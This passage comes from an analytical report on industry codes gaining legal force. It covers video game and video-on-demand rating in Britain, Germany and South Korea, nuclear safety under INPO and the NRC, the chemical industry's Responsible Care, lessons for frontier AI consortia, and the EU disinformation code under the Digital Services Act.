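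PEGI was cheaper than the hybrid because it avoided rating 351 games twice, once for Britain and once for the rest of Europe. Each application took about £500 of staff time, and packaging each version cost about £600. But PEGI charges its fees in euros, and if the euro had risen about 22% against the pound, the hybrid would have been cheaper. The department put no monetary value on the benefits of any option, so these figures couldn't show which was the best value.

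The more important argument was about online play, where the department worried that British children might face players from countries that rated the same game differently. In its example, an adult playing an 18-rated game elsewhere in Europe might unknowingly face a 12-year-old in Britain, where the game had a lower rating. A single set of ratings would remove that mismatch, but it would not keep the child out of the game unless somebody also checked players' ages.

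The consultation also did not settle which body judged games better. The board's examiners spent an average of 110 minutes playing a game that received the lowest rating and 250 minutes playing one rated 18. The board stressed its independence from commercial pressure, and publishers replied that PEGI was the only system designed for games. The department knew that the board and PEGI sometimes rated the same game differently, but neither was consistently stricter.

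In their responses, publishers overwhelmingly supported PEGI, while the board and the Video Standards Council each supported the option that would give it the job. Children's organisations were divided. Parents interviewed by the department favoured PEGI, because many already knew its symbols and liked the pictures that warned of violence or bad language. Byron also supported the decision, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, although she had recommended a different system.

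Game publishers therefore asked for a law even though they already had a voluntary code. The government had shown that it wanted statutory ratings for older children's games, and it had dismissed the voluntary code for shops as by far the weakest option. That left a choice between PEGI's rules and those of a board whose background was in film. By obtaining legal force for PEGI, publishers kept the system they knew and avoided paying for two.

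### The law behind PEGI

The *Digital Economy Act 2010* allowed ministers to designate one authority for games and another for other video works. The games authority makes the final decision on which of them is responsible for a game, and it can pass a class of games to the film authority if that body agrees. The government had hoped to start in October 2010, but the change took effect on 30 July 2012, with the Video Standards Council as the games authority. The BBFC kept responsibility for pornographic games and small games attached to film releases.

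PEGI's 12, 16 and 18 ratings became legally binding, as the government announced in *New rules on video game classification* (2012). PEGI's ratings for younger children remained advisory, as Byron had wanted. Pinsent Masons' *New video games age-rating regime comes into force* reports that a retailer who sold a game to a child younger than its age rating could face six months in jail and a £5,000 fine. One who sold a game without displaying its rating could face two years in jail and an unlimited fine.

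PEGI has therefore been absorbed under government oversight in Britain, even though the same council examines games under the same European system. Local trading standards officers enforce the ratings, and a publisher that rejects PEGI can't lawfully sell most games for older players in British shops. The council also gained the power to keep a game out of the shops by refusing it a certificate, whereas a voluntary label could only warn parents about it.

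Giving legal force to a system designed for about 30 countries carries some risk, because British officials can't rewrite its criteria alone. The council promised in 2009 that PEGI would take full account of "UK sensitivities" and described itself as independent of the games industry, though its statement appears in *PEGI in the UK* (2009) on the website of Video Games Europe, a trade body. The minister's power to designate a different authority is a better safeguard than the council's claim of independence, although no replacement could easily change PEGI either.

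The law also reaches fewer sales than it once did, because it covers only games on discs and other recordings. During the consultation, the council argued that most games would be available only online within about five years. Games have moved online, though more slowly than the council predicted. Online stores can still show PEGI ratings, but as with films, the offence of supplying a disc to a child does not extend to downloads.

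### The rise and closure of ATVOD

Video on demand was different because European law required the state to regulate it. A 2007 directive extended some television rules to "television-like" on-demand services. Providers had to exclude incitement to hatred and material that could seriously harm children, and follow rules on sponsorship and product placement. Governments could enforce these standards directly or through co-regulation.

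The British government gave Ofcom powers to regulate video-on-demand services, which Ofcom could pass to a suitable body. Ofcom's *The regulation of video on demand services* (2009) proposed the Association for Television On Demand (ATVOD), which already ran a self-regulatory scheme. By law, the designated body had to be sufficiently independent of the companies and have enough money to do its job. ATVOD recruited a new chair, chief executive and independent board members. People from outside the industry then held a majority on its board, according to *Regulator ends co-regulatory arrangements for video-on-demand* (Prosser, 2016).

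Ofcom designated ATVOD in March 2010. ATVOD could decide which services the law covered, charge them fees, investigate their programmes and order them to correct breaches. Ofcom heard appeals about coverage and kept the power to fine or suspend a provider. It could also use ATVOD's powers itself at any time. Ofcom hoped this division of powers would give companies a sense of ownership and make them more willing to comply.

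Deciding which services were "television-like" was the hardest part. ATVOD ruled that some newspapers' and magazines' online video services fell under the law, and publishers appealed. In its first review of the arrangement, Ofcom (2012) counted seven published decisions on such appeals. It had upheld two appeals and rejected four, but in three of those four it replaced ATVOD's decision with its own to correct flaws. It sent the seventh case back to ATVOD to consider a precedent set after the service had registered.

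Publishers complained that ATVOD was trying to extend its remit and that an appeal could take a year. ATVOD blamed Ofcom's guidance, which it said had left many questions unanswered. A flat fee in the first year added to the dispute, because small organisations had to pay as much as large ones for regulation they doubted applied to them.

Broadcasters had a different complaint, that ATVOD duplicated Ofcom's work. ATVOD found in January 2012 that 72% of the on-demand services it regulated were, or appeared to be, directly connected to television channels. Ofcom had usually already regulated these services' programmes, under stricter rules, when they were first broadcast. One provider told Ofcom that broadcasters might be "paying to be regulated twice", and another asked whether Ofcom could do ATVOD's work better.

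Ofcom nevertheless kept ATVOD and gave it more freedom. ATVOD no longer needed approval for its guidance and could issue enforcement notices without consulting Ofcom first. Channel 4, BT and other companies wanted the arrangement to continue. Ofcom concluded that the industry's incentives matched the public interest well enough "for the time being". ATVOD expected to serve a ten-year term.

In October 2015 Ofcom (2015) announced that it would take over the regulation of on-demand services from ATVOD on 1 January 2016. The share of adults using these services had risen from 27% to 57% in four years, and Ofcom said that regulating them alongside broadcasting would be more efficient. A statement quoted in Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom to take over VoD regulation from ATVOD* (2015) also cited the growing overlap between television and on-demand services, a European review of digital markets, and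 the need to regulate content comprehensively. ATVOD was then responsible for about 110 services, and Ofcom praised its work.

Johnson (2015), in *Ofcom to take back video-on-demand regulation from ATVOD*, linked the decision to the successful appeals against ATVOD. Ofcom did not give that reason, and the timing only partly supports it. By 2012 Ofcom knew that ATVOD had difficulty deciding which services the law covered, and responded by supervising it less. Further defeats may have changed Ofcom's mind, but the overlap with broadcasting is a better explanation because it matches both the reasons Ofcom gave and the earlier complaints.

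Ofcom's costs support this. In *Future regulation of on-demand programme services* (2015), Ofcom expected the extra cost of becoming sole regulator to be so small that ATVOD's unspent fees would largely cover it. Providers paid nothing in the 2016–17 financial year. DeMarzo and colleagues' model assumes that an industry body can investigate more cheaply than the government, but the opposite was probably true here because Ofcom already had staff who assessed television programmes.

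### Why the other bodies survived

Ofcom closed ATVOD but left the Advertising Standards Authority in charge of advertising on the same on-demand services. Ofcom had already given the Authority responsibility for television advertising, so taking back on-demand advertising would have split the work between two bodies. The two decisions were consistent because both put on-demand services under whichever organisation handled the equivalent material on television.

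No public body in Britain classified films or games alongside the BBFC and the Video Standards Council, so a minister who wanted to end either designation would have to find a replacement or hire examiners. The BBFC also has a public reputation that ATVOD lacked. Parents see its symbols on posters and boxes, while probably few viewers chose a programme because ATVOD regulated it. Councils would still need cinema ratings if the BBFC lost its video work.

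ATVOD also depended on a European directive for its main rules, and Ofcom could enforce them without ATVOD. Osborne Clarke (2015) told its clients to expect "business as usual" because there was no plan to change the rules, and some staff were likely to move to Ofcom. The main difference for companies was that they now dealt directly with a regulator that could fine them up to 5% of their relevant revenue or £250,000, whichever was greater.

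This suggests that industry support is not enough to protect a designated body. Several large companies supported ATVOD in 2012, and a review that year found its performance adequate. But ATVOD was vulnerable because its regulator could do the same work at little extra cost. A private body is safer if it has skills that the government would find expensive to reproduce.

### German ratings as official decisions

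Germany has two systems for protecting children from harmful media, and both took effect in their present form on 1 April 2003. A federal law covers cinema films, and films and games on discs. A treaty among the German states covers broadcasting and online media.

Two industry bodies organise the ratings under German federal law. The FSK has examined films since 1949, and the USK has examined games since 1994. The states' youth authorities place permanent representatives at both. Panels assess whether a film or game could impair the development of children of a given age. A representative can object to the panel's rating or adopt it as an official decision of the states, which makes it legally an act of government.

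The 2003 change affected games most. Until then, the USK's ratings were only advice for shops and parents. Afterwards, a shop could not sell a game on disc to a child below the rated age, and it had to treat an unrated game as suitable only for adults. Publishers have another reason to seek a rating, because a rated game cannot go on the federal list of media harmful to young people, and being listed severely restricts advertising and sales.

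Like PEGI in Britain, the USK thus gained legal force and kept its examiners. But the British minister designates a private authority and leaves individual ratings to it, whereas German officials take part in the ratings. This gives the German states more control over doubtful cases, but it also keeps officials involved in thousands of easy ones.

The treaty gives private bodies more independence. Frank (2008), in *Evaluierung des JMStV*, calls it a paradigm shift, because public authorities had previously done all the supervision. Under the treaty, an officially recognized self-regulatory body makes sure that its members comply, an arrangement Germans call "regulated self-regulation". A joint commission decides whether a body deserves recognition. According to a paper from the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, a state parliament, the commission's members include directors of the state media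 authorities and representatives of the federal and state youth authorities.

Membership gives a company a form of safe harbour. According to the official memorandum published by Medienanstalt Hessen, the media authority of one German state, the authorities have limited powers to supervise and punish a provider where a recognised body is acting. A channel might submit a thriller before broadcast and have the body clear it for eight in the evening, when the commission would have preferred ten. The authorities cannot punish the channel just because they disagree, as long as it followed the ruling and the body stayed within its legal discretion. They can act if the body went beyond that discretion, for example by applying the wrong legal test.

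This protection is stronger than that of the officially approved Dutch data protection codes, where courts still ruled against firms that had followed them. The protection gives companies a good reason to join and to ask for an opinion in advance. A company may stay outside, but then it deals directly with the authorities. Because the standards rest on the treaty, the code has in that respect been absorbed under government oversight, even where private examiners do nearly all the work.

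A body financed by its members may use its discretion in their favour. The commission is supposed to guard against this by continuously checking whether each body remains suitable. But withdrawing recognition is a drastic response to a few lenient rulings, and a body may reasonably doubt that the commission would do it. Purely voluntary codes face the same doubt about whether a threat will be carried out, although here the regulator at least sees the body's decisions regularly.

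By 2008 the states were preparing to evaluate the treaty. *Überlegungen zur Evaluierung* (Ukrow 2008) mentions an expert report meant to provide the scientific groundwork. One way to judge the system would be to have the recognised bodies and independent examiners rate the same programmes, then compare their ratings. This would be a better test than counting penalties, which is a poor measure because the discretion rule itself reduces their number.

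### South Korea hands ratings to platforms

South Korea began with much stricter state control of games. In 2006 it emerged that *Sea Story*, an arcade game that officials had approved, was being used for gambling on a large scale. A new law that year created the public Game Rating Board, and publishers needed a rating before releasing a game.

Developers soon published far more games through app stores than the state board could examine in advance, and Apple and Google kept the games sections of their Korean stores closed. In 2011 the legislature allowed app stores to rate most mobile games themselves. The state board became the Game Rating and Administration Committee in 2013, and a private body, the Game Content Rating Board, took over many ratings for computer and console games.

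Since 2017 the committee has been able to designate companies to rate games across a wider range of devices. Platforms now rate almost all new titles, but the state has kept more control than that share suggests. The committee kept responsibility for rating adults-only games and arcade games, which are the most likely to involve gambling or extreme content, and it can correct a platform's rating after release. In January 2024 the government announced that it would gradually transfer adult ratings to the private sector.

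In Britain, the government gave a voluntary system legal force but left downloads outside the offence. South Korea started with a law that covered nearly every game, then had to delegate rating to companies when there were too many downloads for the state to rate. South Korea's system covers more of the market than Britain's, but it relies on companies that earn commission from the games they rate. Parents therefore depend on the committee to find serious mistakes among a huge number of games already on sale.

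## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry safety codes beside a government regulator

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law requires it to join. INPO is a private body that inspects its members' plants and keeps their grades secret. The chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, followed a far deadlier accident than the one that led to INPO, but for many years companies mostly assessed their own compliance. Both industries also answer to federal regulators, so their history helps show what a private code adds to government inspection.

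### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and coolant escaped from the reactor. The operators misread the signs and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. For several hours they took no action to cool the core, which partly melted. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor but for human failures. The commission called the operators' training "greatly deficient" and blamed both the utility and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing History*.

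The utilities founded INPO the same year. They had an unusually strong motive, because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all the others. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, takes its title from this shared risk. The risk doesn't remove a company's temptation to cut corners, but it gives every other company a reason to stop it from doing so.

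The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which in 2011 proposed INPO as a model for offshore drilling, described how the utilities put pressure on one another. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't make the grades public, but it reveals them to the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where an executive whose plant has done badly has to face the people whose businesses it endangers.

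The utilities' mutual insurer also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers still refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. A utility could legally resign from INPO, but it would probably find insurance harder to get.

This candour depends on secrecy. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold safety reports that an advocacy group had requested, because INPO had provided them voluntarily. The ruling made it easier for INPO to share information with the regulator, but people who live near a plant cannot find out how industry reviewers judged it.

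### Asleep at Peach Bottom

The limits of peer pressure became obvious on 31 March 1987, when the NRC shut down a reactor at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because its operators and shift supervisors routinely slept on duty. They also played video games and had rubber-band fights. The NRC had never before closed a plant for operator misconduct.

INPO had known for years that the plant was badly run. In 1984 it found a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to enforce standards, and later inspections found little improvement. After the shutdown, INPO told the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, that the company's top management was at fault. When INPO repeated the criticism, the board replaced the president and the chairman. The plant restarted in March 1989.

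The NRC describes Peach Bottom as a test of whether INPO would act strongly against a utility that refused to meet its standards. INPO eventually acted, and a private body that can help remove a company's chairman has more power than most trade associations. But its criticism changed little for three years, until the NRC closed the plant and the company lost the income from it. By then, the NRC's chairman was also blaming the company's leadership. The case is therefore better evidence for combining INPO with the NRC than for relying on INPO alone.

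### Two years to prove that training worked

The government's reliance on INPO is easiest to see in staff training. In 1954, before the industry existed, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the NRC's predecessor, argued that plant owners should train and monitor their own operators. Senator John Bricker replied that the public also had an interest in whether somebody pulled the wrong lever, and Congress required the agency to license operators. The agency tested them but left most of their training to their employers.

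After Three Mile Island the NRC raised the pass mark in its exams from 70% to 80% and required more experience, but it was slow to issue full rules on training. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress gave the agency twelve months to produce regulations "or other appropriate Commission guidance". The industry later relied heavily on that alternative.

In February 1984 the NRC's staff proposed a rule based on the "systems approach to training", a method borrowed from the military. A utility would work out what each job required and train people for it, and the NRC would judge the result. INPO had already begun to accredit training programmes, starting with five at a Duke Power plant in August 1983. INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, told the NRC that a federal rule would halt most of this work. Other industry representatives argued that utilities would settle for the legal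 minimum, while INPO was asking for more.

This is a serious argument for a voluntary code, but the industry also had more immediate reasons to want light regulation. Eleven plants were within months of applying for operating licences, and experienced operators were scarce. In June 1984 the NRC voted 3–2 to accept most of the industry's proposals on how much experience operators needed. Senior operators needed only two years' experience, which did not have to be in a power plant. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, who voted against the proposals, wrote that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

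Pressure for a stronger law continued, and in January 1985 Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to create a national academy to train nuclear workers. The industry had by then pledged to have ten training programmes at each existing plant ready for accreditation by a fixed date. In March the NRC endorsed INPO's accreditation and promised not to write new training rules for two years if the industry kept that pledge.

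INPO had its own academy by September, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites, but more than 600 still had no accreditation. The NRC's *Training and Qualification* reports that Zack Pate, INPO's new president, set deadlines and said that utilities that missed them would be publicly identified. INPO was willing to give up some of its usual secrecy when the likely alternative was a federal rule.

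During the two-year trial, NRC staff observed INPO's inspectors and accrediting board and audited accredited programmes at eight utilities. They mainly checked whether each programme contained the elements of the systems approach. In 1988 the NRC declared the programme effective. The review was good evidence that utilities had organised their training properly, but weaker evidence that their staff now ran reactors more safely. The trial ended in the same month that the NRC closed Peach Bottom. The NRC and INPO both attributed the failure there to management and a lack of professionalism. They may have been right, but both had an interest in saying that the training was sound.

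### *Public Citizen* and the 1993 rule

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thought the NRC had not done what Congress ordered. Its first lawsuit failed because it came too late to challenge the 1985 policy and too early to challenge the NRC's refusal to write a rule. The group sued again within 60 days of the 1988 policy. In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, the appeals court in Washington observed that the original policy had encouraged, but not required, utilities to seek accreditation.

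Chief Judge Wald (1990) wrote that the court had to decide whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must issue mandatory requirements or could simply encourage utilities to train their staff. The court held that the NRC must issue requirements, because Congress had asked for "instructional requirements" and a voluntary policy did not contain any. The court did not find that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had done a poor job. In November 1990, the Supreme Court refused an industry group's request to hear the case.

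The NRC's staff drafted a rule the following spring, and the commissioners unanimously rejected it as too prescriptive and likely to disrupt successful programmes. They told the staff to limit the rule to jobs whose training INPO already accredited. The final rule, explained in the NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993), requires each plant to analyse its jobs, derive learning objectives from them, design and deliver the training, test the trainees and revise the programme. It covers nine groups of plant staff, including shift supervisors, maintenance workers and chemistry technicians. Control room operators remain under a separate licensing rule.

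A plant can comply by keeping its accreditation and carrying out the accredited programme, but it can also comply without being accredited. The table compares this arrangement with the earlier policy.

| | 1985 policy | 1993 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must use the systems approach? | No plant, though the NRC called its elements essential | Every plant that holds or seeks an operating licence |
| Who writes the accreditation criteria? | INPO | INPO, which must tell the NRC about changes |
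| Who judges a programme? | INPO's accrediting board, with the NRC watching | The same board, with the NRC able to enforce the rule |
| What happens to a plant without accreditation? | It faces embarrassment, and the industry risks a federal rule | It must satisfy NRC inspectors that its training meets the rule |

Training has been absorbed under government oversight, because utilities must now by law do what they had promised to do voluntarily. Yet INPO kept nearly all of the practical work. Every licensed plant already had accredited programmes, and the NRC expected its rule to add no costs for them. When INPO renamed one of its staff categories, the NRC changed the wording of its rule to match.

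The NRC did refuse one request, from several commenters on the draft, to count accreditation as complete compliance, which would have been a full safe harbour. It instead called accreditation an "acceptable means" of showing compliance, provided that the plant carried out its accredited programme. The NRC also kept the power to inspect. The rule does not incorporate INPO's criteria by reference. That probably makes it safer in court than South Carolina's cinema tax, which failed because a private association's ratings decided who paid.

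The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can watch the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) closely. Under an agreement between them, the NRC learns of changes to the accreditation criteria and can reconsider its position. The NRC also nominates outsiders as voting members of the accrediting board, and its staff observe some of the board's meetings and site visits. But it does not approve the criteria, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the rules of FINRA, which regulates securities dealers.

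A plant that loses its accreditation from the board has not necessarily broken the law, because INPO aims for excellence rather than the minimum set by the NRC's rule. The NRC asks the utility what happened. If the systems approach has broken down or safety is at risk, the NRC inspects the plant immediately and can issue orders. If a plant is on probation, a federal inspector reads INPO's report at the site and publishes a note of any safety problems. The note omits the plant's accreditation status, which protects INPO's confidentiality even when its judgement prompts a public inspection.

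Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had "delegated" some of its authority over training to INPO. The word describes the daily work well but overstates the legal position. Trade journals sometimes used the term "self-regulation", which the NRC considered misleading.

Wilkinson warned that a rule would halt accreditation, but the rule that the NRC adopted did not. The more prescriptive draft might have done so if the commissioners had accepted it. The industry had spent eight years building something the government could use, and when the court ordered the NRC to write a rule, it was easiest to write one around INPO's programme.

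### Fewer federal inspections and new companies

In 2026 INPO's success became an argument for less government inspection. The NRC voted on 25 March to scale back its oversight system. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), this and related changes, some still proposals, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (2026), Nilsen reports seeing an internal document that had recommended cutting emergency preparedness inspections by 56% and security inspections by 48%. The inspectors stationed permanently at each plant would stay.

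Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended the cuts to its inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and he calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive" than the NRC's. Jeremy Groom, another official, said that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning no longer found much. These are reasonable grounds for moving inspectors to other work. But the plants achieved their good record while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting them, so it is not evidence of how they would perform with much less NRC inspection. An NRC employee told Nilsen that federal inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

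Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, cited Fukushima, where Japanese regulators had in effect let a utility police itself before the 2011 disaster. She was warning mainly about political influence on the regulator. The comparison with INPO is imperfect, because a utility that inspects itself has no executives from rival companies checking its work. It applies better to a company that stays outside INPO.

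There may soon be more such companies. Nine firms are taking part in a Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactors, and Camacho found that only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet understand how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. INPO replied that it had agreements or early contacts with a dozen other companies and that most of the leading ones were already involved.

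Many of these firms have never built a reactor, and they have less reason than an established utility to protect a fleet that the public already accepts, but INPO can offer them practical benefits. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns, and an INPO executive estimated that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The link to fewer shutdowns is better evidence of INPO's value than the absence of another American accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, for which the NRC can claim at least as much credit.

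The 1993 training rule matters more if companies stay out of INPO, because anyone with an NRC operating licence must still train its staff properly. On 1 July 2026, however, the NRC proposed to rewrite large parts of its reactor regulations, including Part 50, which contains the training rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes Nieh as wanting to remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that another proposed overhaul followed in September.

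### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical trade association launched Responsible Care the next year, and the American association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept codes on preventing pollution, running chemical processes safely, transporting products, protecting workers, preparing for emergencies and dealing responsibly with customers.

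Chemical companies, like the utilities, feared that one firm's disaster would bring public anger on all of them. But their American association did not send inspectors to grade each plant. For years it relied largely on members' reports about themselves, so a company that did little could still advertise its membership.

Bhopal also led Congress to pass a law in 1986 requiring factories to report their toxic chemical releases every year. The reports were public, so outsiders could check whether the voluntary code made a difference. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), used the reports to follow about 1,500 firms and 3,600 factories between 1987 and 1996.

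Because members tended to be large companies, King and Lenox compared each factory's emissions with an estimate of what a factory of its size and line of business would normally release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and counted a factory as dirty if it released more than the estimate. They found that firms with dirtier factories were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members improved no faster than other firms, and by some estimates more slowly.

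The whole industry was reducing its emissions during these years, so a member could truthfully report a decline that Responsible Care had not caused. King and Lenox concluded that a code without explicit penalties attracts companies that want the reputation it brings without the expense of complying. The study cannot rule out that the code raised standards for members and non-members alike, but it does show that membership was a poor sign of a company's progress.

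Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied more than 3,000 plants, using data from 1988 to 2001, and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Their 2013 article reported a less favorable result, with members' plants releasing about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms.

Their second article that year, on industrial accidents, found nearly the opposite. Membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants, which implies that about four would have happened without it. So the common view that the program failed, which Cusumano and colleagues largely accept for its environmental record, is too broad.

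One likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, while routine emissions may be legal and cost the company little. On this view, the code worked where members already had good reasons to follow it and mainly needed to learn how. The two results come from the same researchers and similar data, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. But both results depend on statistical corrections for which companies joined, so neither is as reliable as a randomised trial would be.

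The American association tightened the programme in the early 2000s by requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. But the auditors check mainly whether a company has procedures for finding and correcting problems, and a factory can have good procedures and still have high emissions. The company also pays the auditor, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses. All three studies use data from before certification took hold, so their results apply to the older version of the code.

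### When inspectors make self-policing real

The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. A factory that reports a violation this way is in effect claiming to police itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used records from 1993 to 2003 to see which factories covered by the Clean Air Act lived up to that claim.

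Factories were more likely to follow through on a commitment to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties. Factories with poor compliance records were also less likely to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can support ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

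This complicates the economists' model, in which an industry body does more because it expects the government to step in. The threat of intervention may be enough to make a company sign a code, but it does not ensure that the company will comply afterwards. Frequent inspection seems to do more to keep companies compliant, perhaps because it reminds managers of their duties and assures them that competitors face the same scrutiny. The finding on poor compliers is an especially serious problem for voluntary codes, since those are the firms whose behavior the public most needs a code to change.

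Short and Toffel's study also bears on the NRC's decision to inspect less because the nuclear industry monitors its own safety. They did not study reactors, and INPO is a much stronger body than any behind the factories' promises. Still, their results suggest that federal inspection helps make private commitments reliable, which is a reason to cut inspections gradually and watch the effects.

### A security programme that lapsed

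The government can also withdraw years after imposing a legal duty. In 2006 Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, meant to stop terrorists from stealing or blowing up dangerous chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security identified the riskiest sites, and each wrote a security plan that the department approved and inspected. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 sites.

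The programme was due to expire in July 2023 unless Congress extended it. The House voted 409 to 1 for an extension that month, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed on 28 July. Two years later Congress had still not restored it. The American Chemistry Council, the industry association that runs Responsible Care, had lobbied for renewal.

Companies may keep their guards and fences, and the government still offers free advice to those that want it. Council members also have a security code that the association added after the attacks of September 2001. But many of the sites in the federal programme belonged to distributors, farm suppliers and other businesses that never joined Responsible Care. A private association also cannot check employees' names against the government's terrorist watch list, as the government did under the federal programme.

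The lapse removed the public authority without creating a private one to replace it. It also shows that absorption under government oversight may not be permanent. INPO's accreditation existed before the NRC's training rule and would probably survive its repeal, because the utilities still pay for INPO and use it. By contrast, many chemical sites had security plans only because federal law required them.

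### Nuclear lessons for AI developers

Frontier AI developers have begun to form consortia. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons each from nuclear power and aviation. From these they develop two recommendations for national regulators and five for consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use companies' expertise and resources without burdening the companies excessively, although they qualify their findings when applying them to AI.

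There is a strong case for using the companies' knowledge. INPO's teams include people who run reactors, and the NRC chose to base its training rule on their work. An AI consortium could likewise set out what a competent safety test involves before any agency has the staff to do so. Including recommendations for regulators is also welcome, since INPO has always worked alongside a regulator.

Other parts of INPO would be harder to copy. Most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories, so one could tell another about a faulty valve without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete directly, and an honest account of a safety failure might reveal how a company builds its models. The research organisation RAND has studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and other industries as possible models for AI, and it gives competitive pressure as one reason to doubt that self-regulation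 will be adequate.

Utilities had also seen a serious accident and what it did to the whole industry. AI developers may share a reputation to some extent, but a company could also hope to win customers from a rival whose model had caused harm. If so, its executives would have less reason than a utility's to press a careless competitor to improve. A consortium could still collect and grade safety practices, but somebody would have to attach consequences to a bad grade, as insurers and the NRC did for nuclear plants.

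## The European disinformation code: from voluntary pledge to part of a law

The European Union's code on disinformation began in 2018 as a set of promises by online platforms and the advertising industry. Since July 2025 the EU has used it in enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, but no company has to sign it. A few months before the change, the largest signatories dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted.

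### A code written with a law in view

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, assessed the first version of the code and published guidance on strengthening it in May 2021. The 2022 version has 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. They include cutting off advertising money for disinformation, labelling political advertisements, giving researchers data and working with fact-checkers. Each company chooses which measures to accept. The largest platforms report on them every six months by answering set questions and providing set figures.

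According to its preamble, the 2022 version of the code was intended to become a code of conduct under the DSA, a law the EU adopted later that year. Companies therefore knew when they signed that their promises might gain legal force.

Twitter had signed the code before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Its first report, early in 2023, contained little data and nothing on fact-checkers. TRT World's *EU calls out Twitter for incomplete disinformation report* quotes Vera Jourova, a senior commissioner, as expecting "a more serious commitment". Twitter left the code later that year. The Commission could criticise the company, but it could not punish a signatory under the code for a poor report or for leaving.

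The remaining signatories asked for official recognition of the code in October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and a board of national regulators agreed to the request on 13 February 2025, and recognition took effect on 1 July.

### What recognition changed

The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" that their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The law leaves much of the choice of measures to the company, which can draw on those in the code.

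According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), "full adherence" to the code may count as an appropriate way to reduce these risks. In return, the independent auditors who examine each large platform every year must also check the commitments it has signed. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* reports that after a negative finding, the platform has one month to address the auditors' recommendations and tell the Commission what it has done. The Berlin-based organisation has itself signed the code.

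A platform might promise, for example, to report how many researchers asked for its data and how many it turned away. Before July 2025, if it left out the figures, it could expect a complaint from a civil society group. Now an auditor can ask for the records, and the Commission can use a bad audit result as evidence that the platform is not managing its risks.

Signing the code does not give a platform a safe harbour. A senior EU official told Euronews (2025) that signing does not "presume innocence". The Commission took the same position on a companion code about illegal hate speech, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech*. A platform could keep every promise and still be fined if the Commission decided that its measures as a whole were inadequate.

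Leaving the code is not an offence, but a recital in the DSA, a passage explaining the law's purpose, allows regulators to hold an unexplained refusal to take part against a platform. Democracy Reporting International reads the law as requiring a company that declines a commitment to show that its alternative works at least as well. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association of fact-checking organisations, argues that platforms should either sign the fact-checking chapter or give up the protection the code offers (EFCSN, 2025).

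*Geschichten aus dem DSC-Beirat* (Windwehr, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, under the DSA in December 2025, partly because X gave researchers too little access to data. The code also covers data access, so leaving it gave X no protection on that subject. But the fine is poor evidence that leaving the code is dangerous in itself, because the DSA has its own rules on access, which X could also have broken as a signatory.

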